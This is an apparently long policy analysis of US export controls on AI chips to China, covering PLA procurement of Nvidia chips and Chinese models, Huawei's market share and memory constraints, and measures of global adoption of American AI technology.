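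These figures are a minimum, because the PLA does not advertise its secret projects. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA publishes such tenders largely to attract companies that have not worked for it before. A large classified cluster would not appear in any of these studies.

Suppliers have also found ways to hide American chips. WireScreen describes military units asking for Nvidia processors inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looks domestic. It also found a 20-million-yuan agreement under which the PLA's logistics force rents time on chips from a commercial provider, Paratera. Customs officers cannot intercept rented computing time, and the November 2026 rule on remote access does little to prevent such rentals because the chips are already in China.

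### Civilian companies and military-civil fusion

BIS justified its broad controls by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 organisations that won AI-related military contracts to see how much the PLA actually buys from civilian suppliers. Close to three-quarters were nontraditional vendors, CSET's term for firms that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had been founded since 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

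That is only about three contracts per firm, and CSET still considers state-owned companies the leaders in this market. CSET is also unsure whether the fusion policy caused the trend, since the PLA may simply be buying from whoever has the technology, as most armed forces do. Either way, an export rule that blocks sales only to known military suppliers would miss hundreds of small companies. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that around a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had sought to supply organisations on the Entity List or affiliated with the PLA.

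Models spread even more easily than chips. McFaul and Bresnick found tenders for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. One from August 2025 called for a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Others called for using DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack". In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released R1, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that worked with the company's models and included "intelligent penetration" of networks.

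Published counts of such tenders vary. Taiwan News cites a Reuters count of about a dozen tenders mentioning DeepSeek in 2025, while Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens over six months. The two counts probably draw on different sets of documents, and neither is large for an organisation the size of the PLA.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to Lutnick about DeepSeek. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Moolenaar said Nvidia had given the company extensive technical help. The military use came later, so if Nvidia had checked in advance how its customer would use the chips, it would have found a commercial AI developer. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so the PLA did not need its permission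 to use them.

To keep the Chinese military from getting AI through civilian companies, the United States would have to stop those companies from training good models at all, which in practice means limiting China's total computing power. Even then, the military could still use American open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese military researchers building on Llama, which Meta trained on its own chips that export controls could not have affected.

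### Weapons and command systems

The PLA calls the use of AI throughout its operations "intelligentised" warfare. The most detailed public evidence of what it wants is a study by Probasco and colleagues of more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the tenders from a larger collection, translated them by machine, and read a large subset, checking the original Chinese.

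Many of the tenders were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander should do. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA values such software partly because it considers its officers weak.

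The 9,000 tenders are less alarming than they sound, because they include virtual-reality equipment, data management and factory automation, and most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues declined to count tenders by military task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The collection is good evidence of what the PLA is trying out but provides little evidence of what it has put into service.

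There is less evidence of finished systems. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The manufacturer's unveiling does not show how well the vehicle works. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters also found a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. The Jamestown Foundation found that some powerful Chinese military institutions support using DeepSeek while others remain sceptical.

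The Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA, which Erickson (2025) introduces in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, provides evidence mainly about the early links in the chain. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes its finding that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading US models. The Pentagon also says that restrictions on high-end processors have constrained China's AI industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Both statements can be true, since the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions.

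No public evidence exists for the last link, the effect in war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and nobody outside the PLA can see how its AI performs in exercises. More AI would not necessarily make the PLA a better force, because a commander who relies on software to make up for inexperience may be more likely to act on its mistakes.

### How much computing power a military needs

Nvidia says the PLA neither needs nor wants its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American technology. After the WireScreen study, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. He said China's own chips could cover everything its military does, "with millions to spare."

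Later statements have cast doubt on the claim that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would not rely on American chips. The Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking them (Bresnick, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, 2026). In November, a commission that advises Congress on China said much the same in its annual report (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). When House members questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in December, he did not repeat his earlier assurances (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026).

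Rizzo's point about quantity is better. ChinaTalk counted 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips at the end of 2025, and the PLA could presumably have as many of them as it liked. By a rough calculation, an intelligence agency that wanted to read 100 million pages a day would need about 5,200 H100-equivalents, less than 0.6 per cent of the Chinese-made chips alone. This calculation takes a page to be 1,000 tokens and uses the rate that ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino assumed, about 19 million tokens a day for each H100-equivalent.

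His comparison with clusters of 100,000 chips is less convincing. Companies need clusters that large to train the largest models or serve millions of customers. A military unit that downloads a finished model needs only a server or two, so a small order can still matter to the unit that places it.

Bresnick, by contrast, thinks that combining data from many sensors, training and running language models, and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced computing power, and that a lack of it may hold the PLA back. He accepts that some uses do not require it, especially computer vision tasks such as recognising a ship or a tank in a picture. Better enforcement would therefore slow some of the PLA's projects but not others.

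Several military tasks improve with more chips, but by very different amounts. With twice as many chips, the password-cracking program hashcat can make twice as many guesses a second. But each extra character in a password of random letters and digits multiplies the number of possibilities by 62, so an attacker would need 62 times as many chips to crack a password one character longer in the same time. AI agents that search networks for weaknesses are more worrying, because ten times as many chips could run ten times as many agents against different targets. Any military unit could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did well in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks.

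Large simulations also take a lot of computing power. The New York Times reports that some of the units seeking American chips simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. For drones, much of the computing happens before the fighting, when developers train the control software in simulation. In flight, a drone must rely on a small chip that uses little power.

Running the military's models probably takes only a small part of China's computing power, and the PLA could get priority in using it. Training them takes far more, but civilian companies do most of the training. This supports Nvidia's view that controls cannot deprive the PLA of chips, but it also supports McFaul and Bresnick's view that slower progress at DeepSeek or Alibaba would leave the PLA with worse models. Cheaper deployment reduces the effect of controls, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two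 Loops* (2026) argues about Chinese industry. Open models need less computing power to run, so China may gain an advantage from using them widely even if controls on training succeed.

The tenders count against Nvidia's position because they suggest that military units could not easily switch from American chips to domestic ones. Costello found that some tenders failed and had to be reissued in another form, and that the military lowered some of its technical requirements. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a cyberwarfare research centre, had particular difficulty after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Some units evidently thought the Nvidia chips were worth waiting for, perhaps because their software already ran on them.

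### Denial, cost and military advantage

If the aim is to deny the PLA any use of American AI chips, the controls have almost certainly failed. One confirmed delivery is enough to fail, and the procurement records contain hundreds of attempts. When Costello asked how many advanced chips in PLA hands Nvidia considered acceptable, he implied that the answer should be zero. No feasible controls could meet that standard, however much trouble they caused the PLA.

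Others have a more modest aim. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, wants to raise China's costs, slow it down and limit what it can build. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) rejects the idea of "a perfect seal". WireScreen's evidence is more consistent with success by this standard, since it includes failed tenders, shell companies and, by Costello's estimate, about a year in which the PLA had to adapt.

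FDD goes too far in treating the black market as proof that the controls are working. By that reasoning, a rise in smuggling shows that the controls hurt and a fall shows better enforcement, so no result could count against them. Pape's objection to Baldwin applies here too. The claim would be testable if FDD specified in advance a price increase or delay that would count as success, such as military buyers paying at least 50% more for a server than they would have without the controls.

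Procurement records could supply some of that evidence. A researcher could compare prices such as the 474-node cluster's, about 835,000 yuan per node, with what civilian buyers abroad paid for the same equipment, before and after each new rule. The records might also show what military units did after their tenders failed. The controls hindered them little if they soon bought Huawei chips and kept the same specifications, but a good deal if they cut their specifications or gave up.

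Testing strict denial requires evidence of where chips end up. Feith supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require makers of advanced chips to build in ways to detect the chips' diversion to forbidden countries and users. These features could reveal American chips at a military site in China, but they would not detect a PLA unit renting time in a commercial data centre or using a model that a civilian company had trained.

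Keeping the US military ahead is a separate aim, because the PLA could use thousands of American chips and still fall further behind. In *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, Stan (2026) quotes the congressional commission's judgement that the overall gap in computing power is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips." That is encouraging for people who hold this aim, but the gap between the two militaries may differ from the national one. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", which would make their value depend on how the Pentagon uses that time.

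To judge this version, analysts would need to know how long each side takes to put a new model into service and how well it works in realistic exercises. Suppose the best Chinese models are seven months behind the best American ones, but the PLA fields a model six months after its release while US forces take two years. The PLA would then be using models as good as the best American ones from 13 months earlier, while US forces would be using models 24 months old. The Chinese military would be 11 months ahead, even if the chip controls were responsible for the whole American lead in model development.

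## Huawei's share of the Chinese chip market

Officials who want Chinese developers to keep using American chips have to allow some sales to them, as Howard Lutnick proposed in July 2025. The usual sign that this approach is working is a fall in Huawei's share of AI chip sales in China. According to IDC, a market research company, that share rose from about 20 per cent in 2025 to 28 per cent in the first half of 2026.

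### The argument for dependence

When a Chinese company fills its data centre with Nvidia chips, it needs fewer of Huawei's. Huawei then has less money to spend on its next design, and fewer programmers learn to use its products. The effect on programmers may matter more, because most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and switching to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes a lot of work. Epoch AI describes how leading AI companies strengthen Nvidia's position by pushing its chips to their limits and running into problems, which Nvidia fixes in its software and takes into account in its next chips.

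Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, which gives them a strong reason to get the most out of every chip, and they tend to publish what they learn. But Epoch still considers CANN years behind CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

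Dependence might also give Washington bargaining power, as Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, argues in *Are US export controls on tech failing?* (2026). He adds that lost sales in China leave American companies with less to spend on research. But a supplier has leverage only if it might stop supplying, and customers who expect that have good reason to find other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that after Lutnick spoke of keeping China dependent, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips.

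Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that before the controls "we had about 95% market share." He has also complained that the policy forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huang wants to sell chips in China, and he did not say how he defined the market. The 95 per cent is plausible, since the brokerage Bernstein still put Nvidia's share at about 66 per cent in 2024, after two years of controls. The $50 billion overstates what Huawei has gained. Huawei itself expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, less than a quarter of that sum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

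Clague traces Washington's dispute with Huawei to 2012, when a House committee called the company a security threat, and to December 2017, when the government restricted its equipment in Pentagon networks. The purpose then was to keep Huawei out of American systems. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List to try to keep it from getting American chips, and later rules also cut it off from chips and memory made abroad. Washington's concern about what Huawei's customers bought came last. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the decision to allow H200 sales came partly from fear that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor to Nvidia.

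### Why the published shares disagree

Estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 range from 8 to 34 per cent. The higher estimate comes from an IDC report that Reuters saw. According to TechNode's summary of the report, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China from January to June and Huawei shipped 572,000. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the total for all suppliers at 2.008 million. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the whole of 2025.

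Bernstein forecasts the 8 per cent share for Nvidia and about half the market for Huawei. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) had reported the forecast by 5 December 2025, three days before the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports that a third firm, TrendForce, forecasts shares of the market for AI servers.

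| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 20% | Khaleej Times |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | TechNode |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 54% | Not given | TMTPost |
| Bernstein, later version | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | ABC News |
| Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | 8% | About 50% | TMTPost; ABC News |
| TrendForce | 2026 (forecast) | 21% for all foreign suppliers | Not given | Deng |

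IDC counts chips, while Bernstein may have measured revenue (neither TMTPost nor ABC News specifies), but that difference cannot account for most of the gap. If Huawei's $12 billion were half the market, the whole market would be worth $24 billion and Nvidia's 8 per cent would be $1.9 billion. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months. Even if Nvidia sold nothing for the rest of the year, that would be about $2,800 a chip, far less than the $20,000 Epoch assumes for the better version of Huawei's current model. Either Bernstein's forecast was too low, or the two firms count different products.

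The estimates may well cover different products. 凤凰网 notes that IDC did not specify which chips make up Nvidia's 34 per cent, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. IDC's 2025 figure of about 2.2 million Nvidia cards suggests a broad definition, because ChinaTalk found only 1.5 million H20s in all of Nvidia's legal sales up to the end of 2025. Even if every H20 had arrived in 2025, about 700,000 cards would have to be something else, such as weaker models or smuggled chips.

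Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI, for example, uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips it sells. Estimates for Huawei agree much more closely than those for Nvidia. For 2025, IDC puts Huawei's total at 812,000 chips, SemiAnalysis at 805,000 and Epoch at 800,000. The disagreement over Huawei's share is therefore mainly about how many Nvidia chips still reach China, and IDC's count is the better evidence because it covers shipments in a period that has ended.

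### Share by computing power

Nvidia was still ahead in units in the first half of 2026, but Huawei may have been ahead in computing power. Epoch expects the 1.5 million chips that Huawei makes in 2026 to equal 880,000 H100s, or about 0.59 each. At that rate, the 572,000 it shipped in the first half come to about 336,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison then depends on what Nvidia sold:

| If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Huawei's share of the two companies' total |
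|---|---|---|
| H20s | 102,000 | 77% |
| H200s | 678,000 | 33% |

The two companies would be level if the average Nvidia chip had half the speed of an H100. Huawei's position is probably somewhat worse than this suggests. Its Ascend 910C is rated at 77 per cent of the H100's speed, but McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the chip performs about 60 per cent as well.

Annual sales are also a poor measure of the chips that developers already use. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips provided only about a third of the computing power available to Chinese organisations at the end of 2025, and American chips presumably provided nearly all the rest. By this measure, Chinese developers still depended heavily on US chips three years after the controls began, though they got some of them through channels that Washington was trying to close.

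Huawei's share is an odd measure of dependence on American chips, because Huawei also has Chinese competitors. IDC gives Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, 7 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Fortune (2025) reports that Cambricon's revenue grew by roughly 4,300 per cent in the first half of 2025. If Cambricon took ten points of market share from Huawei, Huawei's share would fall without a single developer returning to American chips. The combined share of Nvidia and its American rival AMD, 59 per cent in 2025, fits Lutnick's aim better. Huawei's share is more useful to someone who worries about one strong Chinese competitor with a single software system that everybody uses.

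### If Nvidia had kept its sales

A company's share can rise because it sells more or because somebody else sells less. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 44 per cent fewer than it had shipped in the first half of 2025, so its earlier volume was

678,000 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.21 million

Suppose Nvidia had shipped that many again and everyone else had sold exactly what they did. The market would have come to 2.54 million chips, and Huawei's share would have been

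572,000 ÷ 2,540,000 ≈ 22.5 per cent

instead of 28.5. Nvidia's decline therefore added about six points to Huawei's share without Huawei selling one more chip. Huawei's own growth added more. It shipped a little over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, and if it had stayed at that level while Nvidia declined, its share would have been about 17 per cent.

The assumption that other suppliers' sales stay the same is weak, because some companies that bought from Huawei in 2026 would presumably have chosen Nvidia if they could. At the other extreme, every additional Nvidia chip would replace one from another supplier, the market would stay at 2.008 million chips, and the other suppliers would lose sales in proportion to their size. Huawei would then have sold about 343,000 chips, a 17 per cent share.

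The true figure is probably closer to 22.5, because Huawei appears to sell everything it can make. An analyst quoted by ABC News says demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders. If so, more Nvidia chips would mostly have added to China's computing power and taken little business from Huawei.

Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because the restrictions of April 2025 had already pushed the 1.21 million below a normal level. Nvidia said the restrictions cost it $5.5 billion, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, and it recorded no H20 sales to China for a whole quarter. By 2026, Beijing was also limiting Nvidia's sales. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes the decline partly to Beijing's promotion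 of local chips and its requirement that companies seek approval to import even the Nvidia products that US rules allow.

### A large share of a small supply

Huawei could win the whole Chinese market and still be a small producer by world standards. Epoch estimates Huawei's output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power. It makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is roughly a seventh as fast.

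McGuire reached similar figures a year earlier. He generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, it would produce only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third, because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. By his account, 800,000 was double the highest public estimate, and it was four times the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. IDC later counted 812,000, so his extreme case was right for 2025. That is a good reason to distrust low official figures, but it does little to weaken his argument, which already assumed production at about that level.

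McGuire concludes that Huawei is "evidence that the controls are working." His test differs from Lutnick's. He takes the purpose of the controls to be the largest possible US advantage in AI, so he judges them by how much computing power Huawei can supply. A market share of 28 or even 50 per cent doesn't trouble him if the market is severely short of chips.

### The memory bottleneck

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) above all. Epoch breaks down its output for 2026 by the memory that each chip uses:

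| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from earlier stockpiling and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR to cope with the HBM shortage. The chip handles the first stage of answering a user, when a model reads the whole request at once. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than the next stage, when the model writes its answer piece by piece.

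Huawei and other Chinese firms built up their stockpile of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, when they bought about 13 million stacks before the US restrictions took effect. Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, also depended on foreign suppliers for its processor. A teardown found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan, and McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them for Huawei's chips in 2023 and 2024. Some of Huawei's recent market share therefore depends on components that will be hard for it to buy again.

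After that, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of silicon wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch calculates, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch separates the gap into two parts:

gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

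For 2026 this gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200. The overall gap is only about 25 because most of Huawei's chips use other memory. For 2028 it gives 11 × 9, or about 100. Memory will therefore limit Huawei much less by 2028, and the quality of its processors will limit it more.

These are forecasts, and Epoch admits that the part about smuggled memory is guesswork. But the conclusion would hold even if the forecasts were far off. If Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, it would still make only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Its position looks better for work that depends on moving data, where memory bandwidth matters more. By that measure, its output with Chinese HBM alone rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

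### Chip performance to 2030

ABC News cites analysts who consider Huawei's Ascend 950 roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. The 950DT is roughly comparable in memory bandwidth, but the 950 does arithmetic only about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 with 4-bit numbers, and Epoch expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to reach a factor of about 17.5 in 2027.

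The main cause is the Dutch and American block on advanced lithography machines. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030. Huawei can still put more silicon into each chip, and it plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. On that schedule, the Ascend 970 would approach the speed of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared.

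Huawei also compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips and rivals an Nvidia system with 72, though it uses considerably more energy. A planned successor would connect 8,192. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well a system that large works, and each one it sells would use thousands of scarce chips.

At a conference in Shanghai in May 2026, Huawei announced LogicFolding, a way around the lithography block. It stacks two layers of processor circuits so that a chip can hold more transistors in the same area without finer printing. Huawei hopes to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. The first product to use LogicFolding is a phone chip, for which Huawei reports a 54 per cent gain in density.

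Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect and any defect can ruin it. In Epoch's example, a factory that gets 70 per cent of its 137-square-millimetre phone chips to work would get only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips to work. A stack needs two good layers, so about half the phone stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1 per cent of the large ones (0.12 × 0.12). Huawei can improve these odds by using smaller pieces and testing them before joining them. However, it does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

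### Whether the controls created Huawei's rise

Clague argues that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. In his account, the government put Huawei at the centre of its effort to master key technologies, and most of its funding for the industry ends up with the company. One objection is that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, the year before the US put the company on the Entity List.

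But these plans had little effect on what Chinese companies bought. If Huang's figure of 95 per cent is even roughly right, they were still choosing Nvidia almost every time in 2022, after eight years of subsidies. The controls probably did not create Beijing's ambition, but they brought Huawei customers who had previously had no reason to put up with its software. Some of those customers would have come anyway as Huawei's chips improved and demand for AI outgrew supply.

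The other reply is that Beijing itself now keeps Nvidia out. In 2025 many local governments built AI data centres under implicit directives to buy Chinese, Khaleej Times reports. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, but Beijing kept limiting purchases after Washington approved the H200. Not all of Nvidia's lost sales in 2026 can therefore count as a direct effect of US controls. They may still be an indirect effect, because Chinese officials grew more wary of foreign chips after Washington had cut off supplies several times. Nobody can tell how far Beijing would have gone without that experience, though its earlier plans suggest it would have favoured domestic chips to some extent.

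Much of the dispute comes from treating the controls as one policy. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips raise Huawei's share by removing its strongest competitor, while restrictions on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lower it by limiting what Huawei can make. If Washington lifted all of them, Huawei might produce far more chips and still have a smaller share of its home market. An official who wanted only to reduce that share would keep the restrictions on machines and memory and let Nvidia sell freely. McGuire opposes unrestricted Nvidia sales because three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

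The case for selling Nvidia chips to China may become stronger later in the decade. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take little revenue from it, and the main benefit to Washington is that more Chinese programmers keep using CUDA. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. It would then have to compete for customers, and the software Chinese developers had been using until then would affect how many it won.

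## The share of the world that uses US technology

At the end of 2025, chips designed by American companies provided roughly 95 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Over the preceding year, however, developers downloaded more new open-weight models from Chinese companies than from American ones. Officials who want most countries to build on US chips, cloud services and models would count the chip share as a success but not the model downloads.

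### Why officials want other countries to adopt it

American companies can spend revenue from foreign customers on the next generation of chips and models. Those customers also train staff and write software for the products they buy, which makes it easier to buy from the same supplier again. If enough of them do, American ways of programming chips and building on models become standard, and rivals have to match them to compete.

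Sellers can also gain influence by attaching conditions to their sales. In November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Washington could not have imposed these conditions on Qatar's data centres if Qatar had bought from Huawei.

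The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It therefore aims to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world." The plan warns that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sends countries to America's rivals, as quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

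Foreign governments may not welcome US influence. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes the plan for treating the rest of the world as a market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) sees a tension between publicly calling for American "dominance" and wanting allies to build on American technology, since some allies already worry about depending on US cloud providers. A country that buys American chips because they are the best available may still fund an alternative, as China did.

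### Eighty per cent of what?

In June 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI, said that if American technology made up, "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won." MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports the speech. Sacks gave both a number and a date, which officials had not done for most of the other aims.

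The United States had already passed the 80 per cent mark by the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's counts, Chinese-made chips then supplied only about 0.9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. American companies designed nearly all the rest, about 95 per cent of the total. For their share to fall to 80 per cent with the same number of American chips, China would have needed about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what it had.

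By 2030, Sacks's deadline, both China and the rest of the world will have many more chips. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes up to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch's forecasts imply that Nvidia will make around 100 million in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output then stopped growing, Huawei would have only about 15 per cent of the two companies' combined output in 2030. On chips alone, the United States could therefore lose a lot of its share and still win by Sacks's standard.

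A month after the speech, he put the test in terms of market share. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reports that he spoke in Pittsburgh of American companies having 80 per cent of the AI market, and said that 80 per cent for Huawei would mean "we did something very, very wrong." The change of wording matters because an Nvidia chip that a smuggler sells to a Chinese military university is American technology and so raises the share of global compute in the June version, but if the university rents the chip out, the revenue goes to a Chinese institution.

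Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, also said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", but he meant the whole stack of chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes measuring this share as a major complication. One difficulty is that a single task can use technology from both countries. If a bank in Brazil runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, the chips and cloud service count towards the US share and the model counts towards China's.

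Sacks has since looked at other evidence. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 topped a leaderboard for web design code, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A quality ranking may predict which models people will adopt, but it does not show how many people have adopted them.

### Chips, clouds, models and developers

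The United States is far ahead in chips, both worldwide and outside China. Even if Huawei exported every AI chip it makes in 2026, it would supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. It can't export nearly that many while Chinese customers are waiting for chips.

Huawei's best-known attempt to sell AI chips abroad had little result. Bloomberg reported that a Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors by 2026, and that her office withdrew the statement the next day. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Depending on the model, 3,000 Ascends would equal 1,000 to 2,300 H100s. Sales of this size may still matter more than the numbers suggest, because they could give Huawei a reference customer and some local programmers who know its software.

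The US seems to have a similar lead in cloud capacity, since Chinese companies own a small share of the world's AI computing power. But ownership is only a rough guide to the cloud market, because Google and others use many of their chips themselves.

The Qatar deal shows why chips and clouds should be counted separately. Of the 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 are for data centres that US companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. All of them count as American chips, but up to a third would strengthen a cloud provider that isn't American.

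Estimates of model use are less complete, since most companies don't publish how much their customers use each model. One of the better sources is OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13 per cent of the tokens on the service over the previous year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Closed models, most of them American, handled the majority. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who are willing to switch models to save money, so they probably use Chinese models more than ordinary office workers do. However, OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

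Downloads are the measure on which China leads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Among models released in the previous year, those made by Chinese companies received about 17 per cent of downloads, and those made by American companies just under 16 per cent. Most of the other downloads were of models made by individuals, small groups and developers elsewhere. The difference is small, but Meta and Google had been well ahead a few years earlier. China's lead in the quality of open-weight models has probably helped.

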